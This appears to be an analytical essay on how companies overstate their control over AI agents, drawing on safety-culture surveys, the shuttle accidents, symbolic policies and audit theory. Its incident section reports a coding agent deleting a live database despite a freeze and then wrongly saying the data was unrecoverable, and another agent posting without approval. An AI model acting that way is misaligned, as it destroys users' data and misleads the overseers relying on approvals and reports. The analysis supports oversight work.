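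Whether this matters depends on how a company uses the survey. If it wants to reduce incidents by improving the climate, it needs to know that climate affects incidents. If it only wants an early warning, the survey just has to predict incidents, whatever causes them. Even then, answers that mostly reflect last year's incidents could be a poor guide to next year's.

Not every study finds that better scores go with better safety. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) found that safety climate scores were linked to how safely people behaved, but that the link from climate through behaviour to accidents was less clear than researchers commonly assumed. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, report that organizations placed higher on a ladder of safety culture had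 worse safety outcomes. Companies should therefore be cautious about using similar maturity levels to rate their governance of AI agents.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Singer, Meterko and colleagues (2007) report a response rate of about 51% for the US hospital questionnaire. The rate was 38.5% in the survey behind the readmission study, where only 20% of physicians replied compared with 62% of senior managers. It was 27% in Finland and 26% in the nursing homes. People who fear blame may not respond, which would make the front line look too content, while people with a grievance may be especially keen to answer, which would have the opposite effect. The answers alone don't show which effect is larger.

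A serious accident on a North Sea platform raises a harder question about what such surveys can predict. In November 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil, now called Equinor, was preparing to reuse a well on its Snorre A platform, a practice that saves some of the cost of drilling, according to the industrial history site Industriminne. As the crew pulled out a length of casing, the suction drew gas from the reservoir into the well, and the gas escaped through worn casing to the seabed (Equinor, 2005). Helicopters took most of the crew to nearby platforms. About 35 people stayed behind and eventually stopped the flow, breaking several safety rules in the process (World Oil, 2008).

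The gas that leaked at Snorre A could have ignited. Statoil's inquiry blamed inadequate planning, poor understanding of the risk and failure to follow the company's own governing documents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports that a further analysis found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes.

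The platform's staff had taken part in a safety culture survey the year before the blowout. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the survey's results with two investigations of the accident to see how well such a survey predicts safety. A survey can miss the weaknesses that investigators later find, or it can reveal them to managers who then do too little. Either way, running a survey isn't evidence that a company is safe. One accident doesn't settle how well surveys predict safety in general, though, and the comparison favors investigators because they already know what went wrong.

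The inquiry found problems with particular tasks, such as planning the work on one well. General questions about whether management cares about safety may not reveal such problems. A survey about agents would probably be more useful if it covered specific controls.

### Six questions about AI agents

A company could put the questions below, in the same words, to its executives, the engineers who build or maintain its agents, and the people who use the agents every day. Several adapt items from the factory and hospital surveys, but none has been tested on companies that run agents.

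| Question | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "Even when work piles up, people here read an agent's request before they approve it." | Noticing |
| "In the past three months, I have seen an agent here do something it was not supposed to do." | Noticing |
| "If an agent made a serious mistake and only one person noticed, that person would report it." | Reporting |
| "Managers here treat people fairly when they admit to approving a harmful action." | Reporting |
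| "When someone reports a problem with an agent, a person who can fix it hears about it within a day." | Passing on |
| "If our agents made 20 clearly dangerous requests, how many would our checks stop?" | Overall control |

The second question needs a yes or no, the last needs a number, and the others can be rated from 1 to 5. Every question should also allow "don't know". If an executive doesn't know whether people read agents' requests, that is useful to learn, and forcing a guess would hide it.

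Zohar and Luria found that workers were reluctant to answer negatively worded items, so most of the statements describe good practice. But people may agree too readily with positive statements. Differences between groups are therefore more informative than the scores themselves, provided that the groups are about equally prone to agree.

The last question is the most valuable because a company can check the answers with a seeded test. Without the test, it would know only that its staff disagreed. Suppose that executives estimate on average that the checks stop 17 of 20 such requests, engineers estimate 12 and daily users 6, and the test shows that the checks stop 8. The executives believe that the company stops 85% of these requests when it stops 40%, so if they repeat that belief to customers, the control gap is 45 percentage points. The daily users' estimate is too low, but it is much closer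 to the test result.

People have to trust that honest answers won't hurt them. Zohar and Luria's researchers handed out anonymous questionnaires during working hours, collected them on the spot and kept management from finding out who had taken part. The response rate was 88%. A company could get some of the same protection by having an outsider run the survey and report only group results, although it would still be hard to keep answers anonymous in a group of four executives.

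Small groups also make the results less certain. If 1 of 12 executives (8%) and 24 of 60 engineers (40%) doubt that people would report a mistake, the margin of error on the 32-point difference is roughly 20 points. One more doubtful executive would shrink the difference by 8 points. A company of that size should treat a difference as a reason to talk to the engineers, and perhaps to run a test, rather than as a measurement to track from quarter to quarter.

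Asking respondents whether they have used an agent in the past month would also help. Physicians who managed hospitals and still treated patients saw almost as many problems as front-line physicians did. If executives who use agents answer more like daily users than other executives do, the company will have learned that its leaders' confidence comes partly from not using the agents.

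## How uneventful use loosens the rules

People in charge can receive warnings and still not act on them, because they have come to see the warnings as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from a standard because nothing bad has followed from it, and the departure becomes the new standard. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

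A company's own audits may miss this loosening. If staff break a rule, an auditor can catch it by comparing what they do with the rule. But if the company loosens the rule each time nothing goes wrong, staff always comply with the current version, and the auditor can see how much the rule has changed only by comparing it with the original.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The table shows what engineers found after four flights, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

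| Flight | Damage | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Reviewers of the next flight did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol put the maximum possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas passed the first ring in four joints, and heat reached a backup ring | Limited exposure and the backup ring, with a reference to the 1984 decision |
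| April 1985 | A first ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | Engineers blamed a leak test and changed it |

From 1984 on, NASA gave a technical justification for each surprise, and the next safe landing seemed to confirm it. NASA then judged new damage against the damage it had already accepted, although the original design allowed none. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

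The erosion of 0.171 inches was nearly twice the supposed maximum. NASA's booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which barred further launches until someone solved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Challenger flew next. Its launch had no recorded waiver because the tracking system wrongly listed the problem as closed.

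NASA also kept relying on a backup it had officially judged unreliable. In December 1982 it reclassified the shuttle's booster joint because the second O-ring might not seal once the joint flexed, yet a 1985 review still cited that backup as a reason to fly. A company does much the same if it lists human approval as a safeguard after its users have switched to auto-approval.

The night before Challenger launched, managers looked at the temperatures of the earlier flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was obvious. Damage had occurred on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Challenger launched at 31°F. Companies that study only their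 agents' incidents can miss patterns in the same way, so they should keep records of uneventful runs too.

### Whether people broke the rules

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Commission member Richard Feynman, a physicist, compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that it was safe to fly. In *System Effects*, she adds that staff thought they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules.

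She attributes their confidence to the kinds of signals they received. Some were mixed, since a flight with less damage or none might follow a damaged one. Others were weak, such as the damage in January 1985, which followed record cold that engineers didn't expect to recur. Frequent damage became routine and began to look like a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

The Commission's evidence supports much of this account but not all of it. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but the head of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's procedures required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, but managers at that level apparently never heard of the one on this joint. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote to the company's project director to request closure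 of the erosion problem, although his colleagues were still trying to fix it. The director then asked NASA to close it. Russell told the Commission that he had made the request because he "was asked to do it".

Some engineers had objected for years. A January 1979 NASA memo called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", and in July 1985 Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a failure could kill the crew. Vaughan's account explains how most of the decisions could seem reasonable to those who made them, but it doesn't show that everyone was convinced. If her account is mostly right, following the rules more strictly would have done little to save Challenger, because the rules allowed managers to accept the damage.

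### What happened again with Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch and hit a wing. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had handled the foam problem much as it had handled the O-rings. The shuttle's designers had not predicted problems with foam debris, but NASA treated the damage as routine maintenance from the start. The Board compared NASA's record of experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger deviation.

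In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck a space shuttle booster. Managers gave the strike a lower classification than similar earlier ones. They set a deadline for a fix that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. NASA had never tested what such foam would do to the front edge of a wing. Tight schedules and budgets also pushed managers to accept the risk, much as the wish to deploy AI faster has led companies to bypass their own governance.

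One of NASA's reforms after Challenger may have made the foam easier to ignore. The agency began labeling anomalies "in-family" if they resembled earlier ones, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but this left less attention for familiar ones. Vaughan reports that many staff believed the reforms had made NASA a completely different agency. Replacing people didn't solve the problem either, because newcomers who object to a practice may give in once they learn it is standard. A new manager of AI agents can likewise inherit a long list of permitted commands without learning why each one is allowed.

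Worried engineers left a trail of memos about the O-rings but not about the foam, so a company can't count on dissent to reveal that its standards have slipped. The Board agreed with Vaughan, but she worked on its staff and wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so its agreement is not independent confirmation of her theory.

### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

Experiments have found a similar mistake in how people judge risky decisions. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) studied near misses in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In one experiment, two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. The paper found that people who learn that a risky choice ended well by luck tend to judge it as a success and feel safer about the risk. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate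 Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database, and staff can restore it only because someone happened to copy it that morning. A manager may count this as a success because the company lost nothing, but the agent would have sent the same command on a day without a copy. If half of such deletions would cause a permanent loss, four harmless ones in 1,000 runs suggest a rate of about two permanent losses per 1,000 runs, even though none has occurred yet.

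Other near misses, like those in EMA's survey, end well because somebody catches them. A company should therefore record whether a person, a technical barrier or chance prevented the harm. Stressing accountability and the importance of the project may also help. In later experiments, messages that did so led MBA students and NASA managers to examine near misses more critically.

### How little a clean record proves

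Even a record with no near misses is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability p, independently of its other runs. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a record, statisticians often look for the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

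The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result, called the 95% upper bound, is 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs, so a company that makes 10,000 runs a month could still average up to 30 failures a month. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 clean runs are too few to establish that.

If the number of runs per month stays the same, the bound on monthly failures depends only on how long the record is. After m months without a failure, the bound is about 3/m failures a month, whether the company makes a hundred runs a month or a million. To rule out an average of more than one disaster a year by this method, a company would need three years without one.

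The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing a crew per flight. The 87 safe flights between Challenger and Columbia give a bound of 3.4%. Through Columbia, NASA lost two crews in 113 flights, a rate of 1.8%. At that rate, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is about 21%, so even this long run was weak evidence that NASA had solved its safety problems.

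A clean record for an AI agent is usually weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If the company notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 1,000 runs repeat the same 50 tasks, they may provide little more evidence than 50 runs, and the bound for new tasks could be closer to 6%. An attacker can also search for the one request that works, so runs in which nobody attacked the agent are weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack.

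Changing the agent weakens the evidence further. If a company lets an agent delete records for the first time, none of its earlier runs tested whether it would delete the wrong ones, so n is zero for that kind of failure. The effect of a new model or tool is less clear. The agent may behave much as it did before, but no formula gives the number of old runs that should still count. Starting the count again is safer where a mistake could do serious damage.

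An agent's safety record depends on the controls in place at the time, so it may not hold once those controls are loosened. A thousand clean runs with human approval show how the agent and its reviewers performed together. To estimate how the agent would perform alone, a company should start with the requests the reviewers refused. If they correctly stopped eight harmful actions in those 1,000 runs, the agent alone would have had at least eight failures.

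### The comparison with AI agents

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that language models are unreliable, so companies should put security checks between a model's output and any action that follows from it. Instead, teams take a "temporary" shortcut, stop questioning it once it works, and end up treating it as the new baseline. Companies then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Competition encourages this because companies gain more from being first than from being careful. Willison (2025), who recommended the essay, had long wondered whether anyone would care about such attacks before one caused real economic harm and made headlines.

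Rehberger is right about the inference, as the statistics show, but his evidence that standards have slipped is weaker. He mentions agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. These cases show that agents are risky, but not that anyone had loosened a rule. He also sees drift when vendors sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their systems, but such warnings could simply be honest. NASA departed from a written design requirement, whereas some companies may never have had a rule to depart from. Better evidence comes from users who change their settings over time, for example by adding rules that let commands run without an approval prompt.

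In 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, used the same idea to criticize human review. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he describes nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but lose that discipline after weeks of false alarms. He expects people who approve agents' actions to go from doing a good job to an okay one, and soon to a poor one. His comparison is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it fits Anthropic's finding that its testers refused less often later in their sessions.

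Brandwine's nurses stop paying attention, but NASA's engineers measured the erosion to a thousandth of an inch and then accepted it. Fewer false alarms might help the nurses, while the engineers needed a limit that the people under pressure to launch couldn't revise.

Instead of requiring constant approval, Amazon holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity, so anyone reading the logs can tell what it did on a person's behalf from what the person did. Being held responsible should make people more careful about which agents they deploy, but it won't necessarily stop drift. Mulloy told the Commission that he had ultimate responsibility for the boosters' readiness, and he still waived the constraint six times. Amazon also uses fixed rules against destructive actions and caps each agent's permissions. These seem more likely to prevent drift, as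 long as people don't relax them just because a month went well.

### How to tell learning from drift

Loosening a rule can be sensible. Suppose a company requires approval for every edit its agents make to internal notes, and its reviewers have refused only three of the first 50,000, all over spelling. If those reviewers also do well on a seeded test, the company can reasonably drop the requirement and have them check payments instead. To an outsider, this could look just like drift. Four criteria help distinguish sensible loosening from drift, and NASA's handling of the O-rings shows how strict they need to be.

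| Criterion | What NASA had | What a company needs before it drops an approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason | Written justifications for accepting the erosion | An explanation of what has changed since it introduced the prompt |
| A test | Laboratory tests of damaged rings | A seeded test of whatever replaces the prompt |
| A limit set in advance | A predicted maximum of 0.090 inches | A failure rate above which the prompt returns |
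| A way back | A launch constraint that the project manager could waive | A switch that the agent's own team cannot override |

NASA had some version of all four, so a company could have them too and still let its rules loosen. The 0.090 inches was only a prediction, and when a flight exceeded it, engineers explained the excess and carried on. NASA also kept flying after an alarming test in 1985, in which Thiokol compressed O-rings and then moved the metal away, as happens in the joint at launch. At 50°F, the ring had not regained contact after ten minutes.

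Whoever decides whether to waive a limit should have nothing to gain from waiving it. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. In a company, the security team could decide whether an agent that has exceeded its limit keeps its permissions, as long as the team that uses the agent doesn't control the security budget.

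By the first two criteria, Anthropic's switch to auto mode looks more like learning than drift, because the company published its reasons and tested both the old check and the new one. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" after the fiftieth prompt usually has neither a written reason nor a test, so nobody would know whether the developer was right about that command.

### Whether the idea only works in hindsight

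Critics can object that people talk about the normalization of deviance only after an accident. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara, 2024), a paper on drift in hospitals, notes that early warning signs seem to be found after every major accident. Investigators rarely examine organizations that loosened a similar rule and had no accident.

Suppose 90 of 100 companies loosen a rule, ten keep it, and 10% of each group has a serious accident. Loosening the rule made no difference, but investigators would find that the rule had been loosened in nine of the ten accidents and might well blame that. Two shuttle accidents can't show whether loosening rules causes accidents, since both came from the same agency and investigators chose them because they were disasters.

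The objection limits what the theory can predict, but some of the evidence about Challenger doesn't depend on hindsight. The measurement of 0.171 inches contradicted NASA's prediction seven months before the launch, and Boisjoly gave his warning a month later. NASA could also act on warnings it considered serious, and had halted flights over a cracked fuel duct. The waivers were on record, so an outside reviewer could have asked in 1985 why the limit kept changing.

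Companies that run AI agents could make the theory easier to test by recording every rule they loosen, along with the reason, the test and the limit. Researchers could then compare later accidents at companies that met the criteria with those at companies that did not. They could also look for companies that noticed the drift and tightened their rules again, since Vaughan points out that less is known about organizations that reversed such drift.

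## When a written policy is counted as a control

NASA's limits on O-ring damage had some force at first but lost it over several years. Other rules have little effect on daily work from the start. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization keeps a formal policy but does the work some other way. A company can describe such a policy accurately and show it to any auditor, even if the policy does almost nothing to restrain its AI agents.

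### Why organizations keep rules they don't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why organizations such as schools and hospitals have so many formal rules when researchers kept finding that people broke them. They argued that organizations adopt the rules and departments outsiders expect because this brings legitimacy and money, whether or not it improves the work. It can also protect organizations in court. Using an accepted technique, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

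Following the expected rules exactly would often interfere with the work, because the rules are general and the work varies. An organization could reject the rules, or admit that it doesn't follow them, but it would lose support either way. Instead it keeps the rules, lets staff work things out informally and avoids close inspection, which would only document the mismatch. According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies tend to take an organization's credentials at face value.

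This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan describe a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which people assume that everyone else is doing their job properly. At a company with AI agents, a compliance officer may assume that the engineers have built what the policy requires, while the engineers may assume that compliance would have complained if they hadn't.

Meyer and Rowan expect less decoupling where customers can easily judge the results, because success then depends on efficiency. A customer can soon tell whether a support agent answers questions well, but not whether it could delete the customer's account. If the theory is right, companies should describe their agents' usefulness more accurately than their control over them. Meyer and Rowan proposed studies to test their theory but did not carry them out in the paper.

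### A plan for an oil spill

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, had a 248-page plan for such spills. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares the plan with what happened, using documents and interviews from a visit to Alaska that July.

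| | Alyeska's plan for a large spill | The Exxon Valdez |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 8.4 million gallons | Nearly 11 million gallons |
| Wind | 5 knots | 70 miles per hour by the third day |
| Floating barriers | At the site within 5 hours | Around the ship after at least 35 hours |
| Communication | Flawless | Alyeska's president allegedly went back to sleep after the first call |

The response also needed nearly 500,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, and only 4,000 gallons were on hand. The slow response while the sea was still calm clearly made things worse, and some people said it was why a sound plan failed. But faster crews would still have run short of dispersant, and Clarke doubts that any number of barriers would have held so much oil.

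Alaska's regulators insisted that Alyeska plan for a large spill. They then approved a scenario that had two pages of detail and assumed almost ideal conditions. Clarke concludes that such plans are symbols of control over things that organizations may be unable to control.

Clarke later called such plans "fantasy documents" in his book *Mission Improbable*. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would replace whom in case of death. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read any letters. Clarke traces these documents to conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, consultants, protest groups and the press, who all have some say in what a plan must contain, and not only to scheming executives.

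Guillén complains that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents have no effect and saying that they make disasters more likely because people who believe in the plan become less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second view is correct, and it would be the more worrying one for AI agents. If engineers leave out a technical barrier because the policy already forbids the action, the company would have been safer without the policy.

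### Audits of paperwork

An audit should expose a policy that nobody follows, but it may only confirm that the policy exists. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) argues that political demands for accountability produced a boom in audits in fields from medicine to teaching, and that people came to expect more of audits than auditors could deliver. An auditor can't sit in on every lesson or operation. It is easier to check whether a school or hospital has a system for checking itself, so organizations put effort into producing records that an auditor can inspect.

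An auditor of AI agents might ask for the approval policy, the training certificates and the approval log. A bank could have all three in order even if its staff approve every request without reading it.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in *The Audit Society*: it relied heavily on Britain, tended to pick cases because they showed the effect, and didn't explain what keeps the effect going. Hindsight creates the same case-selection problem for theories of accidents. The model in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) also allows for audits that add value, and audits that measure the work itself have succeeded in other sectors. A clean audit of agents is therefore worth little unless the auditor tested the controls instead of only reading about them.

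### "Do not touch production"

Suppose a company wants to keep its coding agent out of production, the live systems that customers use. It can put "do not touch production" in its AI policy, put the same sentence in the agent's prompt, or give the agent a login that doesn't work on those systems.

| | Policy | Prompt | Restricted login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually answers for it | A compliance or legal officer | The team that built the agent | The administrator who sets permissions |
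| What it affects | Employees who read it | What the model tends to do | What the agent is able to do |
| If the agent tries anyway | The change goes through | The change goes through | The system refuses |
| Good evidence that it works | Checks that staff follow it | Many test runs | An attempted change that fails |

A prompt can work so well that people take it for a barrier. Suppose the agent has been told not to change production, and it obeys 99.9% of the time when doing so would be the easiest way to finish a task. A demonstration with 100 such tasks would show no violation about nine times in ten. If such tasks came up 5,000 times a month, the company should expect five violations, and the chance of a month without any would be under 1%. A restricted login can also fail, for instance if an administrator forgets a second copy of the database, but the chance of a violation doesn't grow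 with the number of attempts.

People can mistake a policy for a control because "can't" may mean either that something is forbidden or that it is impossible. An engineer says, "We've told it not to touch production." Her manager reports that the agent isn't allowed to touch production. The compliance officer, who has the policy but has never seen the permissions, writes on a customer's questionnaire that agents cannot change production data. Each version is a fair paraphrase of the one before. The customer could avoid the confusion by asking what would happen if the agent tried to change the data, and when somebody last checked.

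Human review can also exist only on paper. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer can't, in practice, judge independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence or authority. If one engineer must review 300 changes in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, which is too little time to do the review the policy requires.

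Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting the model propose an action but requiring something outside the model to authorize it. They also recommend that companies measure how long reviewers spend on each case, how many planted errors they catch and how often they overrule the system. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is.

### Three incidents

The incidents below show what companies relied on and what they replaced it with. They became public because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often a written rule is enough.

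In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. To control it, he relied on instructions. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, SFist (2025) reports, had directed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted a live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later recovered it by hand.

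There was no barrier between the agent's workspace and the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically", Masad said, according to Tom's Hardware. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

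Much of the coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had "panicked". That statement is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whatever the real cause. Separating the databases works even if the cause is unknown.

In the second incident, at Meta in March 2026, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The answer was meant only for the engineer, whose approval was the control on posting it. The agent posted it on the forum without approval, as The Information first reported from internal messages and an incident report. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees had access to company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity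 rating.

Apparently no technical barrier kept the agent from posting, and nobody checked its advice before it took effect. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that no user data was mishandled and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Clayton added that the employee could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. According to The Decoder, the post was labeled as AI-generated.

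Approval was the control that failed, because the agent posted a message without it. Clayton has a point that a person could have given the same bad advice, but posting without approval is an action, separate from the advice itself. The label was a weaker control, because it warned readers but didn't make anyone check. Meta said it had resolved the issue, and The Verge mentions no change to what the agent can post.

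The third case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance had a "zero-trust" framework, which gives nobody access merely for being inside the company's network. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that the attackers had apparently compromised an engineer's laptop and submitted unauthorized withdrawals. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's later report named an internal AI tool among the steps before the theft.

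A month later, EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reported that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push. Employees' access had therefore become less strict while the framework kept its name, which would make any older assurance about access outdated. This doesn't prove that the loosened permissions made the theft possible.

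Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. It is also limiting employees to the information their jobs require, expanding security training and hiring three outside companies to audit its security. The case is weaker evidence about agents than the other two because, as Constantin reports, the attackers also used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool. Still, a cybersecurity expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* believes that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack.

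### Why a company might overstate its control

Managers can sincerely overrate their control, but they can also have reasons to claim more control than they believe they have, such as wanting to get to market quickly. In EY's March survey of 500 leaders at large US technology companies, 85% said their organization put speed to market first, and respondents reported that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. The 85% figure may overstate how reckless companies are, because the only other answer offered was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", which few would choose.

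Haste can leave a company with weak controls, but the pressure to exaggerate them comes from customers or regulators who won't accept a fast launch without an assurance. A company might write a policy in a week but need three months to rebuild its permissions. If the customer asks only for the policy, the company can close the sale in the first week and then has less reason to finish rebuilding the permissions. Regulators can create the same incentive, as Alaska's regulators did when they demanded a scenario for a large spill and accepted an unrealistic one.

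Concern about liability might lead a cautious lawyer to welcome a written policy but worry about a test. The policy helps a company argue that it took reasonable care, while a record of a failed test could help an opponent argue that the company knew of the danger. A specific false claim can also lead to a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to use phrases such as "robust human oversight" that no test could contradict. They can't rely on such phrases when a buyer insists on a number.

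Organizations may also overestimate their control because they trust a supplier's assurances. OpenAI told ChatGPT users that they were "always in control", and other companies can make similar promises about their agents. A bank that buys an agent may repeat the supplier's promise to its own regulator in good faith. Even though the exaggeration began with the supplier's sales team, the bank still has a control gap and is responsible for a claim it never tested.

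### How to tell show from belief

The control gap has two parts, which a company or researcher could measure separately by finding out what managers privately believe:

stated control − actual control = (stated control − private belief) + (private belief − actual control)

Suppose a company tells customers that its reviewers catch 95% of dangerous requests. Its managers, asked in confidence and paid for accuracy, estimate 70% on average, and in a test the reviewers catch 40%. The gap between the company's claim and the test result is 55 points, of which 25 are exaggeration and 30 are sincere error.

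Researchers could also tell a random half of managers, before they answer a survey, that a test will follow. If those managers claim less control than the rest, managers probably claim more control in ordinary surveys than they believe they have. The difference would be only a rough measure of this exaggeration, because expecting a test may also make sincere managers think harder.

After an incident, dated documents are better evidence of whether an overestimate was sincere. If a manager received a test result of 40% in March and signed a claim of 95% in June, an honest mistake is hard to believe, though managers do misremember bad results. Giving an insurer a lower figure than the company gives its customers also suggests insincerity. Refusing a cheap test is more ambiguous, because people might refuse either to hide something or because they are certain of the answer.

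Alyeska's plan shows how a document can be partly sincere and partly for show. It called a large spill "highly unlikely", and Alyeska's representatives may well have believed this, since they still described the chance of a major grounding as negligible when Clarke interviewed them after the spill. It is less clear that they believed in the planned response. Clarke reads the disclaimer as a sign that Alyeska had little faith in the two pages that followed.

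### When a policy for show becomes real

Defenders of symbolic policies can reply that these policies sometimes lead to real controls. Meyer and Rowan say that people who commit to an organization's façade also commit to making things work "backstage", and that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Suppose a company hires a head of AI governance mainly to reassure customers. To justify her job, she asks for a list of agents, finds that nobody has one, and makes the engineers compile it. Within a year the company may have a working register, even though no executive originally cared about having one.

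A written standard also gives staff something to hold the company to. In an incident that did not involve an agent, a Meta program for tracking employees exposed data inside the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees the program had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. The review had not prevented the exposure, and employees asked why. But without the review, they would have had a harder time showing that the company had broken its own rules.

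How often this happens probably depends on how much power the new staff have. In EY's March survey, 50% of respondents said their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt a high-priority project that failed safety or ethical standards without asking anyone. Another 42% said it would take the board or the chief executive. These are again claims about control, and leaders may never dare to use the authority they have, so evidence that they had delayed a launch would be more convincing than their job descriptions.

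Oil spill plans suggest that even a legal duty to test may not be fully carried out. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress required offshore plans to provide for training, testing and unannounced drills. Yet during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, Mufson and Eilperin (2010) reported that the US regulator had approved the oil companies' plans each time and allowed them to drill for oil. *Contingency Planning*, a legal commentary, finds it unsurprising that untested plans worked badly, and calls for full-scale tests that mobilize the ships, equipment and crews listed in a plan. Binance's three outside auditors can similarly either read the new access rules or use an ordinary employee's login to check what it gives access to.

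## How to measure the gap

Testing an employee's login measures a small part of actual control. To find its control gap, a company should first write down its claims about control as numbers. Someone independent then measures the same quantities, and the company reports each difference with its sign and uncertainty.

### Recording the claims

The company has to collect the claims before testing because people may revise them once they know the results. A manager who learns that reviewers caught 60% of dangerous requests may sincerely remember expecting about that. Whoever answers customers' questionnaires or reports to the regulator should supply the estimates, since outsiders rely on that person's claims. The company can also ask engineers and daily users the same questions to see whose estimates are closest.

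A phrase such as "robust human oversight" has to become a number with a definition. An invented company might start with these claims.

| Claim | What the company must define |
|---|---|
| The register lists 95% of our agents | What counts as an agent, and on what date |
| We review 80% of risky actions | Which actions are risky, and whether a person or software reviews them |
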